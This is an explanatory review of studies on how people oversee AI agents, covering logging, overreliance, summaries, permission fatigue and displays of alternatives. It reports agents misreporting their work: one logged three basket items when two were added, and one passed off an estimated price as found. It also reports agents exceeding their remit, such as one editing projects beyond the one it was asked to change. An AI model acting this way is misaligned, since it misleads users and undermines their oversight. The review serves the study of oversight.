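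According to Zhu and colleagues, nobody can currently see which memories an agent ignored. If the user had added in July that early flights were fine during the holidays, the assistant might have failed to save this, saved it but not found it, or found it but not acted on it. Each fault needs a different repair. The notes the assistant used do not show which fault occurred, so the log should also include what the assistant searched its memory for and everything the search returned.

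A similar problem arises when an agent hands part of a task to a sub-agent. For example, a user may ask for the cheapest hotel near a station with step-free access, and the main agent may ask the sub-agent only for "the cheapest hotel near the station". The sub-agent does this correctly, so its trace contains no mistake, and the main agent's trace may contain only a hotel name. The message between them left out step-free access, so the software has to store that message in full, along with whatever else the sub-agent could see. It also has to store the sub-agent's complete reply, because the main agent may drop a warning when it passes the result on. Each sub-agent's record should carry an identifier for the request that started it. Otherwise nobody can tell which records belong together when the system is working for many users at once.

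The log should keep what an agent saw as well as where it looked. The annotators of Who&When sometimes had to revisit the websites in an agent's browsing history to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. This check becomes unreliable once a page has changed, so a stored copy is much better evidence than the address.

Even a complete record may not show where a decision was made. Suh and colleagues note that when several agents debate and revise a plan, the outcome can emerge from the exchange rather than from any single step. A user who asks which agent decided to drop the requirement for step-free access might have to read the whole discussion or trust a summary of it.

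## What users do with the information they are given

Even a faithful explanation may not help the person who reads it. Users can overrely on an agent by accepting a result that is wrong or does not suit them, or rely on it too little and redo work that it did well. In experiments with agents, extra information has often made people surer of their judgement without helping them catch more mistakes.

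### Explanations that persuade

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that explanations can make people accept an AI's judgement more often, whether or not it is correct. A review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that a person and an AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which wordy reasoning traces impaired people's performance and left them poor at judging how well they had done.

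An experiment by Park and colleagues suggests how much stated reasons matter. The researchers gave 121 people eight everyday dilemmas and a choice of three AI advisers. Participants most often chose the adviser that argued from their own values but recommended against the decision those values favoured. That adviser got 40% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. But agreeable reasons did not always persuade participants to let an adviser act for them. When they imagined using the advisers for new tasks, they chose no adviser 12% of the time for a consultation and 38% of the time for acting on their behalf.

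In maze experiments by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), explanations reduced overreliance on the AI when the maze was hard to solve unaided and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to verify. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) also reduced overreliance with designs that made people think before taking the AI's advice, though participants liked the most effective designs least. An agent's list of actions offers neither benefit, because it is slow to check and users usually read it when they can already see the answer.

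### Ten wrong answers out of twelve

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, reports three studies at Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm who had some experience of AI agents. The studies used Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that operates a web browser. Few products show their users more than Magentic-UI, which displays the agent's plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Users can edit the plan and take over the browser, and the agent needs their approval for actions it cannot undo.

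Participants in the first study ran three tasks at the same time. One of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online basket went wrong, as did five of ten attempts to collect recipes for tuna appetisers. The third task was the Seattle Aquarium comparison mentioned earlier, for a family of four making four visits in a year. Ten of the twelve attempts at this task ended in a wrong answer.

In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, which was the most common fault. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer, even though the researchers marked generously and accepted any default the participant had not ruled out. The aquarium also charged different prices on different days. The three people who noticed this each wanted a different calculation, using the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices. A better display could have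 revealed this choice, but each family would still have had to decide which prices to use.

Reading the record sometimes misled users. In the failed pizza order, the agent had logged three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the basket held two. Another participant saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and trusted it anyway. Several people read only the final answer, or looked further only if something in it seemed odd. An estimated ticket price looks much like a real one, so it gave them no reason to look further.

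The study shows that experienced users can miss a mistake that changes the answer even when the whole record is on their screen. With only twelve people and three tasks, it is too small to provide an error rate for web agents.

### Why a reasonable process misled people

Nine of the twelve participants found the record frustratingly long or repetitive, so the second study tested three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A text with citations explained the answer and linked its claims to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet, each ticked or unticked, and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged whether the answer was right after the agent had finished the task.

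| Summary | Correct judgements when the agent was wrong | Correct judgements overall | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 seconds |
| Text with citations | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

Each summary came with its own three tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. The reasons people gave are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable, and one added, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

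An agent can open the right website, look for the prices and add them up, yet still guess one of the prices, so a reasonable process is only weak evidence that the total is right. Suppose a user thinks an answer is 70% likely to be correct, and the process looks sensible for 95% of correct answers and 85% of wrong ones. Seeing a sensible process should raise the user's confidence only to 72%. If every price had a source on the page for 95% of correct answers but only 20% of wrong ones, finding those sources should raise it to 92%. Participants seem to have become as confident after seeing a sensible process as they should have been only after finding the sources.

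Users catch some errors by comparing the agent's steps with the ones they would have taken. One participant noticed that the agent had never checked whether the person who wrote a review had a child, as the task required. But this comparison doesn't reveal an error when the user would have made the same assumption as the agent. The evidence shown to users also came from the steps the agent had taken, and one participant complained that they could check the answer only by following those steps. The earlier finding that plausible plans can mislead the people who approve them probably has a similar cause.

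People needed to see the process to make sense of the details, so hiding it did not solve the problem. Participants went back to the full record eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. One participant described the specification's context as "very torn apart".

### Faster checks and more confident mistakes

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues put the specification next to the full record. Clicking a requirement or an assumption scrolled the record to the relevant text and screenshot. The display also marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the original one, and half of the answers in each set were wrong.

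The paper reports its results as effect sizes, which divide the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 271 seconds on average with the old display and 230 with the new one, an effect of −0.65. Their accuracy barely changed, from 73% to 77% (0.18). When they missed an error, their confidence in the wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale (0.85).

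The paper's averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with the old display and the same number with the new one. The whole improvement in accuracy, two judgements out of 48, came from people rejecting fewer correct answers. The finding of increased confidence is based on only 11 missed errors with each display, and the margins of error for both the increase in confidence and the time saved reach about zero.

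The ticks may have caused some of the false confidence. The researchers prepared the lists by hand but followed the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly believed it had met got a green tick. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, which could be correct even when the prices were wrong, and to miss errors elsewhere. But they could use a browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which would have narrowed any difference between the displays.

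A user who misses an error but remains doubtful may look again before paying. The study did not follow participants that far, so it doesn't show whether their extra confidence would have led to worse decisions.

### Checks that could not have found the fault

Programmers can run an agent's work as well as read about it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed 36 people using a coding agent for six short Python tasks. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code, in two it made a mistake that automatic checks exposed, and in two it made a mistake that the checks missed. Participants could read, edit and test everything, and the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

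Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, users did something beyond the compulsory checks, but much of what they did could not have revealed the fault. For example, one program was supposed to total a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its code would not necessarily expose this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

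In 23 cases, participants ran only general checks of this sort. In 40 they tested something specific to the requirements, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the fault. In five of those 35 cases, participants failed to recognise the evidence, and in four they recognised the fault but failed to fix it. A display can therefore show the user the decisive fact and still fail if the user doesn't understand what it means.

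Halfway through, the researchers told participants how well their first three solutions had worked. Participants then fixed 18 of 35 hidden faults, up from 10 of 36. They checked about as often as before, but more of their checks were relevant to the requirements, and they interpreted the results better. Their confidence stayed almost the same, so although they had become better at finding faults, they still couldn't tell any better when they had missed one. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

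Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden faults and advanced Python programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so people do not seem to learn how to check an agent just by using one often.

Users may be more alert for a while after a visible failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the two. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so the drop is weak evidence at most. It is consistent with *The Oversight Fallacy*, in which Passi and Singh warn that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because its users grow complacent.

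### Permission requests and habit

A permission request tells the user about a single action while they can still refuse it. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about these requests and surveyed 115 more. About 48% of the respondents who answered questions on permissions said they read requests carefully. Some 34% said they skimmed, 21% approved by default, and 34% had become less careful over time. Fatigue, time pressure or overload sometimes led 42% to skip the agent's written reasoning or stop reading it early. The true figures may be worse, since people seldom overstate their own carelessness.

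About 77% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at requests they had not expected. Someone who clicks through routine requests can apparently still read a rare and alarming one carefully.

Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate among users for requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This alone does not prove that the users are careless, since most of the requests may deserve approval. Salerno and colleagues describe a more telling experiment by Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the agent's remit. Letting people write rules in advance blocked less of this overreach than asking them about each action did. For most of the rules, participants chose "ask", which postponed the decision until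 the agent was running.

Users can also approve an action without knowing whether it serves the task. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed other projects too. Another refused several requests, after which the agent tried a different approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether that approach complied with the refusals. Each request had described a file operation or a command, but these users cared about the purpose of the action.

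### Showing what the agent did not do

These records don't show users which other results they might have got. A separate team, also led by Grunde-McLaughlin, tested a display of alternatives in *Agentic Path Maps*. The team chose data analysis because a question about data often has several defensible answers, depending on which statistical model the analyst picks and which other factors the model includes.

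The 48 participants knew some statistics but were not experts. One question was whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs, and another was whether group size helps capuchin monkeys win fights. For each question, nine analyses designed by experts gave results that ranged from negative to positive. Participants stated what they believed, saw either one result or several with the choices behind them, and then stated their belief again. The researchers measured how far a result had pulled each person:

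weight = (final belief − initial belief) / (displayed result − initial belief)

The weight a person gives a result is 0 if they ignore it and 1 if they adopt it. Someone who starts at 2, sees a result of 10 and ends at 6 has given it a weight of 0.5. When participants saw several results, they put about 0.28 less weight on an extreme one, an effect of −0.63, and their final beliefs were closer to the middle of the nine results. They also spent about 138 seconds longer on the display and found the task more demanding.

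The single result was always the lowest or the highest of the nine. The researchers chose these extremes to test whether people anchor on whatever an agent returns, and found that they do. But the design makes a single result look more dangerous than it usually is. A real agent might return the middle result, and a user who adopted it completely would end up with the belief the study treats as least misleading. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much harm alternatives would prevent in ordinary use.

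After seeing analyses that pointed in opposite directions, participants moved their estimates towards the middle, but gave a range of plausible values only slightly wider than after seeing one analysis. Some said they had looked for the single correct analysis, and one admitted choosing the analysis that best matched an existing belief. Showing people alternative analyses can thus correct the answer they settle on without making them much less sure of it.

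The study also gives the best evidence for offering alternatives unprompted. When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 participants named a specific factor or model that the agent could have used. Showing three results worked nearly as well as showing nine, so a display may not need to be large.

### Comments on a run in progress

Users could also learn about an agent's choices while they wait for it to finish. Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's chat that lists choices the agent has made without instruction, suggests ideas to explore, and answers questions about the run. Sidecar cannot change the agent's work. Sixteen people from a large technology company completed two open-ended tasks, one with Sidecar and one without. Half made short promotional videos and half built small web tools. The figures are median ratings out of 7, except in the first row.

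| Measure | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Share of waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Attention drifted from the task | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Considered alternatives they would not have thought of | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Understood what the AI was doing | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Noticed choices they had not asked for | 5.0 | 6.0 |

The changes in the last two rows could be due to chance. Those two ratings bear most directly on transparency, so the results do not establish that Sidecar made the agent easier to understand, although it did keep people at their task and give them ideas. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. In interviews, six participants described discovering an unwanted decision while the agent was still working, and one of them stepped in after realising what kind of game the agent was building.

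Pu and colleagues compared Sidecar with having no panel, so the list of choices, the suggested ideas or the chat could each have produced the effects. They did not measure whether the finished videos and tools were better. A typical wait lasted little more than a minute, and some participants found the panel gave them too much to think about in that time, especially when it raised matters several steps ahead. Others got information at the wrong level. One designer with no coding background learned about gaps in an algorithm but wanted to know where the agent had got its spacing and font.

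### Asking, listing and showing

When a user leaves a choice open, the agent can ask before deciding. Half of the participants in the first Microsoft study liked these questions and wanted more, and some wanted them asked all at once. This works for preferences the agent can foresee, such as a budget or a diet. But many choices turn up only during the run, and the questions add up. If a task contains 40 open choices and each question takes 15 seconds to read and answer, the user spends ten minutes on them.

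Listing assumptions lets the agent finish without interruptions, but the user then has to notice any assumption that is wrong for them and work out what difference it makes. Participants in the second Microsoft study praised the lists, and two used them to find errors. In the third study, three people disagreed with an assumption and would have changed it. Two people, including one of those three, suspected that something was missing when a list was short or empty. The tasks in that study had fixed answers, so assumptions were less likely to matter than they would be in daily life.

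Showing alternatives afterwards reveals how each choice affects the result. A teacher might skim past "assumes state residents" but would probably stop at two totals that differ by $200. The agent has to work out several results to do this, and *Agentic Path Maps* does not measure how much computing that takes. An agent also can't try out actions that it cannot reverse, such as buying the tickets, though it can still price them in three ways.

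None of these remedies works if the agent fails to identify a choice it made. This problem mostly did not arise in the experiments, because experts had designed the alternative analyses and the Microsoft researchers wrote the lists of assumptions by hand. Only Sidecar generated its list during the run, and Pu and colleagues did not report how many of the agent's choices the list missed.

None of the studies compared the three remedies with each other. *Agentic Path Maps* compared showing one result with showing several, but no group saw one result with a list of its assumptions. The new display in the third Microsoft study added assumptions, requirements, highlights and links together, so the effect of the assumptions alone is unknown. To compare the remedies directly, researchers would give each participant some private facts before the task, such as living in another state, without hinting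 that the facts matter. They could then count how often people ended up with a result that suited those facts after being asked, after reading a list of assumptions, and after seeing alternatives. They should also record how long each method took and how often it interrupted the user.

Until somebody runs that experiment, it seems sensible for the agent to ask before it does anything irreversible, show alternatives when they lead to clearly different results, and briefly list the remaining assumptions.

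### Whether the extra effort is worthwhile

Passi and Singh argue that agents need deliberate points of friction where users can inspect or redirect the work before a small divergence becomes a serious failure. Some evidence supports this. The people who saw several analyses took longer and were harder to mislead, and about two-thirds of them preferred that display to the simpler one. The programmers who fixed a hidden fault spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, against 5.8 minutes for those who missed it, although the repair itself may account for some of the difference. Some of Sidecar's users enjoyed the additional thinking, and one said the wait went by faster because there were decisions to make.

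The first objection is that people may check less carefully outside a study. These participants had set aside an hour for a study, and the researchers paid many of them. Several in the Microsoft studies said they would not check so thoroughly in everyday life. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees objected that approving requests defeats the purpose of a fast assistant if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another, with three hours to deliver some work, read none of the code and shipped it once it ran. More effort does not reliably improve accuracy either, as the example of the programmers who ran the wrong tests shows.

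Both sides can be right, because the burden of the extra time depends on how often users face it. An extra 138 seconds is a small delay before a school spends its trip budget. For someone who gives an agent 20 small jobs a day, it adds up to 46 minutes, and that person will soon stop reading.

Users can be spared some of the work of supervising agents. One respondent to the survey wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools so that they would not have to pay attention all the time. Passi and Singh object to making users responsible for safety without giving them the means to supervise, because users then take the blame for failures they could not have prevented. They want companies that deploy agents to assign oversight only to people who have the time, training and authority to act on what they find.
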